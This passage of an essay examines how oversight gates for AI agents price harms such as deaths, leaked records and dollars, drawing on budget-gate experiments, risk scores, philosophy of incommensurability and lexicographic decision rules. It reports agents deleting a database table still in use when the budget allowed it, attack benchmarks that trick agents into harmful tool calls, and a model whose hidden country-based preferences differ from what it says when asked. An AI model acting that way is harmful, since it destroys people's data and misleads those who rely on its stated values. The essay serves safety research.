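Deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. The gate never allowed a destructive action when the budget was below that amount, but more than half of the runs executed one when the budget was just above it. An administrator who raised the budget by only 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, would in effect have switched off the protection, because the average loss at 6,500 was close to the $988 to $1,226 that the models caused with no gate.

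The choice of model also mattered once the budget was large enough. In a smaller live test, a budget of 500 prevented every loss in all 30 runs, although the models typically made one or two further risky proposals after their first refusal. In all five of their runs with a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted a table that was still in use. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a cap doesn't predict which permitted actions an agent will take.

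A gate that blocks everything prevents all losses but is useless, so Chen's simulation of a refund desk also charged for refusing legitimate requests. Without a gate, the average loss was $302. A budget of 400 cut it to $52 while releasing 63% of the agent's authority, measured as a weighted share of the actions it proposed. At 1,000, the gate released everything and the loss returned to $302. Releasing half of an agent's authority took a budget of 289 at the refund desk and 6,457 in the database, about 22 times as much. A hospital therefore shouldn't use its billing agent's cap for the agent that manages its records.

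The classes would also miss some of the hospital's harms. Reading data is free, as in the insurance method described earlier, so an agent could open 20,000 psychiatric files without using any of its reserve budget. Chen keeps a separate budget for reads but leaves pricing privacy to future work. Small payments are also free, which gives an agent a reason to split a large refund into coupons. And if the hospital stored the reminder in C as an ordinary setting, the gate would class the change as a modifying write because software can restore the old value, even though that wouldn't undo the harm to a patient who had already taken the wrong dose.

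Chen writes that reversing an external commitment, an obligation to an outside party, "cannot be priced at any budget", yet the gate gives actions that make such commitments a reserve and runs them when the budget covers it. In a replay of recorded airline bookings, raising the budget from 500 to 750 let reservations through, and the gate's measure of loss rose from 24.9 to 356. If the hospital believes that no price is right for an action, a larger budget shouldn't allow it.

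### Adding harms without money

Some systems add up harm in points instead of dollars. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a set of tests in which attackers try to trick agents into harmful tool calls. Its Blast Radius Score combines the sensitivity of the affected data or system, the impact of the action, how far the damage spreads and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate, 20%, but one scored 89 times as high as the other. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, also argues for grading harm but uses seven ordered levels instead of a sum.

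Points can also count toward a budget. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the operator gives each resource a blast-radius value between 0 and 1 before the agent starts work. With each action, the gate adds the resource's value to a running total, and it allows only resources whose value fits within what remains below the agent's ceiling. This works much like Chen's reserve. The hospital would still have to choose the values. If it gave the patient database 0.9 and the billing system 0.3, one use of the database would count as much as three uses of the billing system.

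Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how such weights can go wrong. They start with a simple risk score for a bank's AI agents:

risk = (impact × autonomy) + sum of tool weights

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. A tool that only reads internal data has a weight of 0.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, has a weight of 5. One invented agent only indexes documents and has 60 read-only tools. Those tools add 60 × 0.5 = 30 points, as much as six tools for irreversible transactions. The agent's total is 32, higher than the 29 for an agent that values the bank's collateral under the same formula.

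Their solution is to limit the tool total to 20 and give it less weight:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (tool total, at most 20)

The indexer's score falls from 32 to 9.2, and the collateral agent's becomes 15.8. The number of tools alone can no longer move an agent out of the lowest risk group. But the limit also applies to dangerous tools, and four irreversible ones are enough to reach its 20 points, so an agent with 40 of them has the same tool total as the indexer. The revised score depends on someone having rated the agent's impact and autonomy correctly.

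Money scores can also let many small harms outweigh a large one. But few bank managers would accept the first formula's weights if they were written in dollars, because those weights equate the damage from ten tools that read internal data with the damage from one that sends wire transfers.

### Exchange rates from a language model

A hospital that found all this pricing too difficult might ask a language model to judge each proposal. The model would then be trading deaths against records and dollars at rates nobody had written down. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tried to measure rates of this kind. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility, a number for how strongly a model favours an outcome, to the answers. For N units of a good X, such as lives saved in one country, they used the curve:

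U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> × ln(N) + b<sub>X</sub>

Finding the amounts of two goods that have equal utility gives an implied exchange rate between them. In the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The same model may answer no if someone asks it directly whether it values one country's people above another's.

The ratio of ten depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. A difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10 if a is 0.5, but only 1.8 if a is 2. When a model's answers barely respond to the number of lives, a is small, so even a mild preference for one country produces a very large ratio. GPT-4o did show a preference that no hospital would want in its gate, but the exact rate is less certain.

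In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five other models and 50 outcomes. They asked for the same choices with no context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, and models generally ranked saving a life above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The money value of a life varied by a factor of 1.89. A hospital model with that much variation could price action C at $56,800 in one setting, below the $75,000 cap, and at $107,000 in another, above it. The researchers didn't test a medical setting, so the variation in a hospital could be smaller or larger.

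These preferences may have little effect on the quality of models' work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when it serves an outcome they rank highly, such as saving more lives. Blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of outputs showed no such effect, even though the models' utilities for the two outcomes usually differed widely. This is somewhat reassuring about an agent doing ordinary tasks, but less so about a gate, because a model deciding whether to allow an action is making the kind of direct choice in which the preferences do appear.

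Chen's gate avoids the problem by having fixed code, not a language model, set the price. The hospital could do the same and still use a model to estimate how many records an action touches or how likely a leak is. People can check those estimates against logs and past incidents. The prices of $300 per record and $14.2 million per death would stay in a file the model can't edit, along with the name of the person who approved them.

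## Objections to putting all harms in one unit

The money score treats a death, a leaked record and a lost dollar as different amounts of the same thing. A member of the hospital's ethics committee might object to that however carefully the finance department had chosen the prices. But "you can't put a price on that" has several meanings, and each would require a different change to the gate. The philosopher Ruth Chang complains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that the word "incommensurable", literally "lacking a common measure", covers a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Four claims matter here:

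- No unit measures both harms, so nobody can say how much worse one is than the other.
- Nobody can rank the harms at all. Neither is worse, and they aren't equal.
- A correct ranking exists, but money gives a different one.
- Pricing some harms is wrong in itself, even if the price is accurate.

Harms can be ranked without a common unit, though people often assume they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who is sure that oatmeal is better than cereal but can't say how much better. A hospital manager can likewise be sure that leaking 20,000 psychiatric files is worse than losing $500. That ranking is enough to choose between two actions, but a daily cap requires adding their harms together, which a ranking alone doesn't allow.

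### Why a reserve of money may not cover an agent's harm

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper dated 22 August, makes the fullest argument that harms caused by agents lack a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They start from bank capital, the money a bank holds to absorb unexpected losses. Capital depends on three features of those losses. First, the losses share a unit, so one sum can cover them all. Second, absorption is additive, so an extra dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss whichever loan went bad. Third, the losses are reversible, because later income can replace lost money.

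Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm from agents has none of these features. They see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and say that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Containment, such as human review, rollback and narrow permissions, is what protects people from an agent, and a hospital can't use spare review time as rollback. A unit of containment also doesn't offset a fixed amount of loss. In their simulation, early units of review capacity each cut a measure of severe losses by $4,056, and late ones by $589. No reserve can make a stolen dataset private again.

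Some harms are irreversible, but that is more an objection to money as a remedy than to money as a measure. The hospital uses its price of $14.2 million for a death to decide beforehand whether to take a risk, without claiming that the money would undo the death. The complaint about hidden judgements is also weaker if the hospital publishes its constants.

Instead of a single number, Nagaraj and Lee propose a set-valued risk measure, whose result is a list of every containment setup that would make the agent acceptable:

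ρ(X) = all setups m for which X(m) is in A

Here X is the harm vector with no containment, X(m) is the harm that remains under setup m, and A is the range of harm the institution will accept. A is defined by a limit on the tail loss for each kind of harm, in that harm's own unit, and a maximum probability of an irreversible catastrophe. For the hospital, one acceptable setup might be two nurses checking messages and a one-day delay on every records transfer. Another might be one nurse and an agent with no bulk access to records. The hospital could then choose the cheapest acceptable setup.

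In a simulated customer service deployment, 53% of the combinations of review and rollback were acceptable, but only 38% were when the attacker was stronger. Below a certain level of review, no amount of rollback was enough. A weighted sum of the two would not reflect this minimum, since a high score for rollback could make up for almost no review.

The paper's main theorem about a single agent is stronger. It says that against some irreversible harms, review and rollback fail at any budget. Suppose each irreversible event costs at least θ and happens with probability p, and the institution limits its average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. Even if review and rollback removed every other loss, that average would be at least:

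θ × (p ÷ 0.01), or θ itself if p is above 1%

With the paper's values of $50,000 for θ and about 0.6% for p, the result is nearly $30,000, twelve times the $2,500 limit. The simulated average is higher, about $148,000, because most events cost more than the minimum. Only prevention (removing the agent's ability to perform the action) can bring it down to the limit.

The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. But action gates are meant to stop such actions, and review stopped many of them in the paper's own earlier simulation. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a fraction q of these actions, the minimum falls to 1 − q of its value, and that anyone relying on the assumption has to defend it for the system in question. To lower the minimum from $148,000 to $2,500, review would have to block about 98% of these actions. Anthropic's gate blocked 89% of the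 dangerous commands in its test, so the hospital may well need prevention too. That would be because gates are not accurate enough yet, and a better gate could remove the need. All the parameters are illustrative, so 98% is not a target for a real hospital.

The theorem doesn't depend on the lack of a common unit either, because the irreversible events in the example are payments in dollars. With these figures, the dollar limit on tail loss was stricter than the separate limit on the probability of catastrophic actions, because it required the company to make 99% of those actions impossible instead of 90%.

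*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices irreversible powers instead of removing them. Under the paper's conditions, permission to take an irreversible action that nobody can hedge always costs more than the action's safe default. But the capital required for the whole agent may not rise, because it depends on the worst thing the agent is already allowed to do. A hospital that looked only at the total could therefore give its agent a second irreversible power and see no change in the capital required.

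### Two hundred records against $60,000

At $300 a record, exposing 200 records is exactly as bad as losing $60,000. Suppose a manager compares the two, both certain to happen, and judges that neither is worse. The small-improvement argument tests whether this means they are equal:

1. Neither the leak nor the $60,000 loss is worse than the other.
2. Losing $59,000 is better than losing $60,000.
3. Losing $59,000 is still not better than the leak.
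4. If the leak and the $60,000 loss were equally bad, anything better than losing $60,000 would also be better than the leak.
5. So they are not equally bad.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal in value. If the leak and the loss are incommensurable, no exact rate between them is right, so raising or lowering the $300 would not correct it.

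One reply is that the manager is just unsure which is worse. The better evidence put the price of a record between $110 and $485, so the leak could be valued anywhere from $22,000 to $97,000. A manager that uncertain wouldn't change their mind over $1,000. Step 3 would then reflect only this uncertainty, and the conclusion wouldn't follow. This probably explains most of the hesitation over medical records, since the manager doesn't know who will read the files or what they will do with them.

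Uncertainty about the consequences may not fully explain why it is hard to put a price on a harm. Suppose the manager knew exactly what would follow: three patients would sleep badly for a month, one would have to tell her family about an illness before she was ready, and the rest would never notice. The manager might still not know whether $1,000 should settle the matter, and it is hard to say what other fact would help.

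Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, offers the different explanation that "better than" and "worse than" are vague. Some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and more measuring wouldn't settle it. If "worse than" is vague in the same way, then it is indeterminate, rather than false, that the leak is worse than the loss, and the argument gives no way to distinguish this from a real failure of comparison.

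A third possibility is that the two are roughly equal. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of the paper's arguments starts with a clear case, such as losing $6 million being worse than leaking 200 records, and then reduces the loss a dollar at a time. A one-dollar change surely can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the loss and the leak must still be comparable at $60,000. Since neither is worse at that point and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

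*Parity and Comparability* objects that this assumption about small changes may already contain the conclusion. Someone who thinks that comparison becomes impossible somewhere between $6 million and $60,000 will deny the assumption. The step-by-step reasoning is also suspect because it can seem to prove too much. It also doesn't seem that a one-dollar change could turn a clearly worse loss into one that isn't worse, yet at some step that happens.

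The hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute, because every side agrees that losing $6 million is worse than leaking 200 records and that losing $60 is better. The hard cases are in between, where the gate from the last section would pass action B at $374 a record and block it at $376. If the manager is only unsure, a correct cutoff exists but nobody knows it. If the comparison is vague, or the harms are on a par or incomparable, there may be no exact cutoff. Raz didn't think this makes choice irrational, since he held that people can have good reasons for choosing between incommensurable options (Boot, 2017). But a person then has to make the choice, because it can't be calculated.

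### Harms that money ranks wrongly

Other critics accept that harms can be ranked but object to using dollars to rank them. In *Pricing the Priceless*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) call cost-benefit analysis "a deeply flawed method" that repeatedly gives biased results. They distrust the prices, and they also object that a total leaves out who gets hurt and that discounting makes harms far in the future look trivial. Discounting reduces future amounts on the grounds that people prefer money sooner. At 3% a year, a $1,000 harm that occurs in 30 years counts as $412 today, and at 7% it counts as $131. That makes sense for a hospital's repair bill, because the hospital can invest the money in the meantime. A patient whose genetic data leaks this year and who loses a job because of it 30 years later has no such investment, unless somebody sets the money aside.

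In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson objects to the evidence behind the prices. Wage studies treat workers in dangerous jobs as selling some of their safety for pay. But a roofer who takes such a job to support two children may be meeting an obligation to them, so the wage may not show what the roofer thinks a life is worth. Anderson also argues that people's choices as consumers can differ from the policies they would defend as citizens. For example, someone who buys the cheapest phone plan may still want strict privacy laws.

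These are good reasons to distrust particular prices, but they don't rule out a single scale. The hospital could stop discounting harms to patients, or give more weight to risks to people who are already badly off. It could also compare health harms in years of healthy life, much as Tengs and Graham compared safety programmes by years of life saved. But to put a leaked record on that scale, the hospital would have to decide how many days of health a patient's embarrassment is worth, which is no easier than pricing it.

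### Trades that people refuse to consider

Raz also argued, more radically, that refusing to put a price on friendship is part of being a friend, because someone who would give up a friend's company for the right sum doesn't value it as a friend does. Anderson similarly argues that different goods call for different attitudes, such as love or respect, and that treating something as a commodity can express the wrong one. On this view, a more accurate price would be just as objectionable.

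The argument doesn't establish that friendship and money are incomparable, since a person could refuse the offer because the friendship is worth far more. People who would be insulted by such an offer also move to distant cities for better-paid jobs, and their friends usually forgive them, so the wrong seems to lie in selling the friendship directly. The hospital might draw a similar line. Using $300 a record to decide how much to spend on encryption looks like taking confidentiality seriously. Using the same arithmetic to approve a transfer, because it saves more than $300 for each record it is expected to expose, looks more like selling confidentiality.

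In one experiment from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine "taboo trade-offs", such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt a child. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of them, while socialists found even some of the ordinary purchases offensive. These two groups had only 12 and 14 members.

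In a second experiment, 228 participants read about the director of an imaginary hospital. For some, the director could either pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on things like equipment and salaries. For others, the director had one liver and two dying boys. Participants also learned what the director chose and whether the decision had been quick and easy or slow and difficult.

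When the director had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, outrage was highest (5.71) if he thought for a long time and kept the money, and lowest (1.51) if he saved Johnny at once. Outrage was about 3.4 if he saved Johnny after long thought, so people objected to the hesitation itself. When the choice was between two boys, people preferred him to hesitate, and outrage averaged 3.18 after a slow decision and 4.37 after a quick one. Tetlock and colleagues connect this with Raz's idea that merely making certain comparisons betrays a commitment.

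The results show that many people object to weighing a life against money, even when the person doing it ends up saving the life. A hospital that prices deaths therefore risks its patients' trust, however high the price. But outrage doesn't prove that the weighing is wrong. The libertarians and the socialists judged the same trades differently, so they can't both have been right. The participants also didn't learn how many other children the $1 million of equipment and staff might have saved. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that careful wording can make such trades seem less taboo, which suggests that people are reacting partly to how the trades are described.

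### What the Pinto memo was for

The most notorious price on a life appeared in a 1973 memo by Ford. Four years later Mother Jones (1977) published its figures:

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
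| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's memo does not support the usual story about the Pinto, a small car. In that story, Ford knew that the fuel tank could burst into flames when another car hit the Pinto from behind, but left the car unchanged because paying off the victims would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The memo's heading refers to fuel leaks in a federal rollover test, and its figure of 12.5 million vehicles is far too high to count only Pintos, since the 1978 recall covered about 1.4 million cars. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the record in 1991. According to WardsAuto's summary of the findings, the memo was about American vehicles in general, did not cover the cost of lawsuits, and was meant for federal regulators, who put a value on life themselves. Ford was arguing against a proposed rule. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto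 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further and argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the car resulted from the routine work of separate departments.

This doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), the car failed rear-impact tests that the rival Chevrolet Vega passed. It had about as many fatal accidents with fire as other small cars (7.0 a year per million cars, against 7.3), but one analysis put its death rate in rear-end fires 22% higher. Schwartz warned against reading much into the 22% figure.

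A critic of the memo could accept putting a price on deaths and object only that the price was too low. The regulators' figure of $200,000 a death consisted mostly of lost earnings. It is worth roughly $1.5 million in 2025 dollars, about a ninth of today's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. With the other prices unchanged, the rule would have broken even at about $690,000 a death instead of $200,000. At today's value, preventing the 180 deaths would alone be worth $2.6 billion, against a cost of about $1.1 billion in 2025 dollars, so the same method would have favoured the rule.

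Many people, however, object to the existence of the memo more than to the figure in it. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that California's highest court encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, but Schwartz thought many companies avoided doing so because juries found it unconscionable. The economist Kip Viscusi later found that mock jurors punished a company more heavily for having done such an analysis, even when the analysis used a higher value of life. A company that stops writing these memos still has to make the same design decisions, such as where to put the fuel tank.

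### The case that every policy implies a price

Sunstein, who co-wrote the privacy survey described earlier, and Viscusi are among the leading defenders of pricing risk. Their main reply to critics is that nobody can avoid pricing it. Suppose the new reminder in action C would save the hospital $30,000 in nurses' time but add 0.004 expected deaths. If money and deaths are the only considerations, going ahead means valuing a death at $7.5 million or less, and refusing means valuing it at $7.5 million or more. If the hospital won't state a figure, its decision still implies one, but its patients can't challenge that figure.

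The reply applies even to Nagaraj and Lee's system, which never adds one kind of harm to another. Their solution shows how much the institution would save on containment by slightly loosening its limit on each kind of harm. At the margin, the institution was paying 1.6 times as much to avoid a unit of data exposure as to avoid a unit of compliance breach, so its limits implied an exchange rate between the two harms, even though they supposedly have none.

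This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the hospital could avoid trade-offs by refusing to discuss them. It is less convincing as an answer to Raz or Anderson, who object to certain reasons for acting. A parent who drives a child to the cinema accepts a tiny risk to the child for an evening out, but wouldn't necessarily let a stranger impose the same risk for the price of the tickets. An implied price describes what somebody did, and people could act for many different reasons and produce the same figure. The figure is also the same whether the people at risk agreed, whether anyone paid them, and whether they or the hospital got the benefit.

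Defenders also point out that pricing a small risk is different from pricing a person. Johnny was a particular child, and anyone who turned him down knew who would die. Action C adds only a tiny risk for each patient, and people often accept risks of that size for convenience or pay. This difference is a good reason not to apply the reactions in Tetlock's hospital experiment directly to the reminder. It also explains why the same person can approve of a price for road safety and be appalled by a price for Johnny.

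That still leaves the patients' consent, which the hospital could seek by telling them about the new reminder and letting them keep the old one. Compensating them is harder, because even if the hospital paid them the entire $30,000 it saved, each would get $7.50, about half the $14.20 price that the money score puts on the risk. That price also stays the same if the danger is concentrated on a few patients, as it may be and as it was for the patient with the drug allergy. If all the danger fell on 40 dialysis patients, they might reasonably ask why the sickest people in the hospital should bear the risk of a change that saves nurses' time.

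### What each objection would require of the gate

If deaths, records and dollars have no common unit but people can still rank many combinations of them, the gate can compare proposals but can't add up their harms. The hospital would have to replace the $150,000 daily cap with a running total for each harm in its own unit. An action that reduced one harm and increased another would go to a person unless the hospital had already ranked that combination.

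If some harms can't be ranked precisely, whether because of vagueness, parity or incomparability, a single price per record is too exact. The gate could use a range of prices and decide automatically only when every price in the range leads to the same decision. A costs $60,000, which is under the cap of $75,000 per action, so it passes. B costs between $22,000 and $97,000, and C costs between about $32,000 and $79,000 using the earlier range of values for a statistical life, so a person would decide both. That person should record a reason for each decision, since the score can't supply one.

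Answering the objection that money ranks harms wrongly would require a smaller change. The hospital could keep a single score and change the weights, as long as the gate also recorded who would bear each harm, so that an average didn't hide the harm to the 40 dialysis patients. Nagaraj and Lee's argument about irreversible harm concerns what the agent is able to do, so it leads to a different remedy. Unless the hospital could show that its gate catches nearly every bad transfer, it would remove the agent's permission to export records in bulk and have staff run those transfers in a separate system.

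The objection that pricing deaths is itself wrong would require the largest change, because raising the price doesn't answer it. At $1 billion a death, the $75,000 cap would still allow an action with a one-in-14,000 chance of killing someone, if it did no other harm. The hospital would instead have to remove deaths from the score and block actions that risk them, whatever the savings. But almost everything a hospital does carries some risk of death, including not sending a reminder, so a gate that blocked every such risk would block nearly everything. The hospital would still have to decide how small a risk the gate may ignore.

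## Separate limits, vetoes and mixed rules

If the hospital takes deaths out of the money score, the gate still needs a rule for them. The hospital can set a maximum for each harm or rank the harms by priority, and both can work without putting a dollar value on deaths.

### Three rules that keep the harms apart

Let d stand for an action's expected deaths, r for its expected exposed records and m for its expected dollars lost. A gate with separate limits checks each of these against its own maximum:

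allow the action if d ≤ 0.01, r ≤ 100 and m ≤ $50,000

Suppose the medical director set the limit on deaths, the privacy officer set the limit on records and the finance director set the limit on dollars, without consulting each other. Action A fails because its $60,000 loss exceeds the dollar limit, and B fails because its 200 expected exposed records exceed the records limit. C passes because its 0.004 expected deaths are within the limit on deaths.

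A strict lexicographic order has no maximums. It ranks action x above action y if:

- x has fewer expected deaths, or
- they tie on deaths and x exposes fewer records, or
- they tie on deaths and records and x loses less money.

To turn a ranking into a decision, the gate has to compare each proposal with an alternative, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing adds no deaths and exposes no records, it ranks above B and C however much money they would save. A ties with doing nothing on deaths and records, so the gate could allow the write-off if it saved the hospital more than $60,000 in debt-collection costs.

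An order with slack treats small differences as ties. The hospital chooses a tolerance for each harm, and the gate narrows its options in steps:

1. Find the option with the fewest expected deaths, and keep every option within the tolerance of it.
2. Do the same for records among the options that remain.
3. Choose the cheapest option left.

Separate limits are the easiest of these rules to explain and check, but they ignore combinations. An action with 0.009 expected deaths, 90 exposed records and a $45,000 loss uses 90% of every limit and passes. At the hospital's prices it would score $199,800, above the $75,000 cap. The hospital could add up the percentages of each limit that an action uses and stop the action if the total reaches 100%, but this is still a form of money score, because it treats 0.01 deaths as equal to 100 records and to $50,000. A rougher fix is to have a person review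 any action that uses more than 50% of each of at least two limits.

### What a strict order assumes about risk

A strict order has no exchange rate between deaths and dollars, and an economist might call that irrational. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain exactly which assumption it gives up. The standard theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who considered a person choosing between gambles. If the person's preferences satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility:

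- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Independence: if a coin toss will decide between a gamble and some fixed alternative, the alternative doesn't affect which gamble the person would rather have in the toss.
- Continuity: if q is between p and r in value, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

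Pricing harms depends on continuity. Suppose the hospital could lose nothing, lose $1, or cause a patient's death. Continuity implies that some small chance of the death, with no loss otherwise, is exactly as bad as losing $1 for certain. For a hospital that values a statistical life at $14.2 million, that chance is one in 14.2 million. Anyone who believes that no chance of a death, however small, is acceptable to save $1 rejects continuity.

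In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if a person rejects continuity but keeps the other three axioms, their preferences still fit an expected utility calculation. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the person compares the lists lexicographically, using later numbers only to break ties in earlier ones. A strict order can therefore be as consistent as a money score. Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is or which harm comes first.

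Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, which produces a list of two numbers. It singles out one unsafe outcome, o†. For any gambles p and q that cannot lead to o†, and any probability ε above zero:

ε × o† + (1 − ε) × p is worse than q

Even the slightest chance of o† decides the comparison, no matter how good p is or how bad q is. The researchers prove that a person who accepts this axiom and the other assumptions compares actions by their probability of avoiding o†, and considers everything else only when those probabilities are equal.

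The hospital would have to define o† carefully. If o† means that at least one patient dies, the rule ignores how many die. Action C has a 0.01% chance of killing anyone with the shared fault, which could kill 40 patients at once, and about a 0.4% chance with independent risks, so the rule would rank the shared fault as much safer. Putting expected deaths first in the list would make the two cases tie, which still wouldn't satisfy a hospital that is especially worried about disasters.

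No price per death reproduces a strict order in every case, because a large enough sum of money will always outweigh a small enough risk. A very high price can reproduce it for a limited set of actions. If the gate rounds expected deaths to the nearest millionth and no action can lose more than $10 million, any price above $10 trillion per death always puts deaths ahead of dollars. A committee that finds $10 trillion absurd should hesitate before adopting the strict order, since both rules would lead to the same choices.

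Nor does Hausner's theorem describe someone who thinks that deaths and dollars are incommensurable in Raz's sense, because that person rejects completeness.

An agent planning under a limit on its average harm may do best by acting at random. Suppose the hospital allows an average of 100 exposed records per transfer. A fast transfer exposes 200 records on average and costs nothing extra, while a slow one exposes none and costs $10,000 in staff time. The cheapest way to stay within the limit is to choose between them by coin toss each time. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this behaviour to planning under limits, which violates independence as well as continuity. With a strict order, there is always a best plan that involves no randomness. A gate that checks each action separately also avoids the coin toss, because it would refuse the fast transfer.

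The researchers acknowledge that a strict order suits only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Teaching an agent to follow a ranking

Computer scientists have tried to build lexicographic orders into learning agents since at least 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended that work to modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their agents have several rewards, ranked by priority. An agent estimates how well each available action would serve the top priority and keeps those within a tolerance of the best. It then does the same for the next priority among the remaining actions.

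Learned estimates hardly ever tie exactly, so without the tolerance the lower priorities would almost never count. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their agents eventually learn the correct strict order. For an important group of their methods, one condition is that the tolerance is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions, but nobody can generally know that gap in advance.

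They also proved a weaker guarantee for larger tolerances. In the long run, the agent's shortfall on its top priority is at most:

tolerance ÷ (1 − γ)

The discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, the shortfall can reach 100 times the tolerance. A hospital with a tolerance of 0.0005 expected deaths per decision might therefore accept up to 0.05 over the long run, more than twelve times the risk in action C.

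In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding unsafe squares, and each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. One lexicographic agent was the safest agent tested but earned no reward, and it may have learned that staying away from the goal was safest. Two other lexicographic agents matched the safety of most of the competing methods and earned the most reward, so the lexicographic approach didn't always stop an agent from pursuing the goal.

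In another test, agents drove a simulated car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as the top priority. With every method, the agents crashed about as often as a driver choosing at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on its first goal works on its second. In a hospital, it would be a reason to shut the agent down, because a gate that can't identify which actions are less likely to kill patients shouldn't go on to choose the cheapest.

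A better reason to use a ranking is not knowing what level of safety is possible. A limit set too low blocks every plan, and one set too high permits risks the agent could easily have avoided. A ranking doesn't need a limit, because the agent looks for the safest plan available.

Slack has its own problem, which appears when the hospital compares three ways to introduce the new reminder:

| Version | Expected deaths | Cost |
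|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist checks every message | 0.0040 | $50,000 |
| Pharmacist checks a sample | 0.0044 | $30,000 |
| No check | 0.0048 | $10,000 |

A strict order picks the full check, which costs $20,000 more than the sample and avoids 0.0004 more expected deaths, or $50 million per death avoided. With a slack of 0.0005 expected deaths, the gate treats the two as tied and picks the sample because it is cheaper. But if the pharmacy has no staff for a full check, the sample becomes the safest option. Having no check is then within the slack, so the gate picks no check. Removing an option the gate had already rejected has led it to a worse decision. The hospital can prevent this by measuring slack from a fixed level of risk, which turns the slack into a limit.

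### Tiny risks and large populations

A strict order works badly mainly because almost every action carries some risk of death. Suppose the software estimates that writing off the invoices in action A has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, because the letters to patients add to a van's deliveries, while another action has no risk of death but is certain to expose all 20,000 patient records. Under a strict order, the software would choose the leak. At the hospital's own prices, that means accepting $6 million of harm to patients' privacy to avoid 1.4 cents' worth of risk to life.

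The gate can't estimate risks to nine decimal places either. If two actions each have a true risk of about one in a billion, a strict order will favor the one with the slightly lower estimate, and the records and dollars will never count. In practice, this could leave most decisions to estimation errors.

A probability floor fixes this by treating any risk of death below, say, one in a million per patient as zero. Most actions then tie on deaths, and the gate can compare their other harms. But the hospital has to choose the floor, which is a judgement about trade-offs that the strict order was supposed to avoid. At $14.2 million per death, a one-in-a-million risk is worth $14.20, yet the hospital would accept a risk just below the floor to save a cent and refuse one just above it however much it could save.

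A limit on individual risk can allow a large total harm. Action C adds a risk of exactly one in a million for each of 4,000 patients, so it passes a limit of one in a million per person. It would still pass if a national health service sent the same reminder to 40 million people, because each person's risk would be the same, but 40 of them would be expected to die. The hospital's price for a death would put those deaths at $568 million.

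The gate therefore also needs a limit on total deaths. With the medical director's maximum of 0.01 expected deaths, C could go to at most 10,000 patients. The gate still needs the limit on individual risk, because only that limit would protect the patient with the drug allergy.

Small risks add up, so the hospital also needs a yearly maximum. A maximum of 0.5 expected deaths would allow 125 changes like C. Setting a maximum would also force the medical director to say how many deaths a year are acceptable, which is easy to avoid when the only limit is on each action.

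### Exchange rates implied by thresholds

The hospital's three managers never discussed what a death is worth, but their limits have an implied exchange rate:

implied rate = limit in dollars ÷ limit on the other harm

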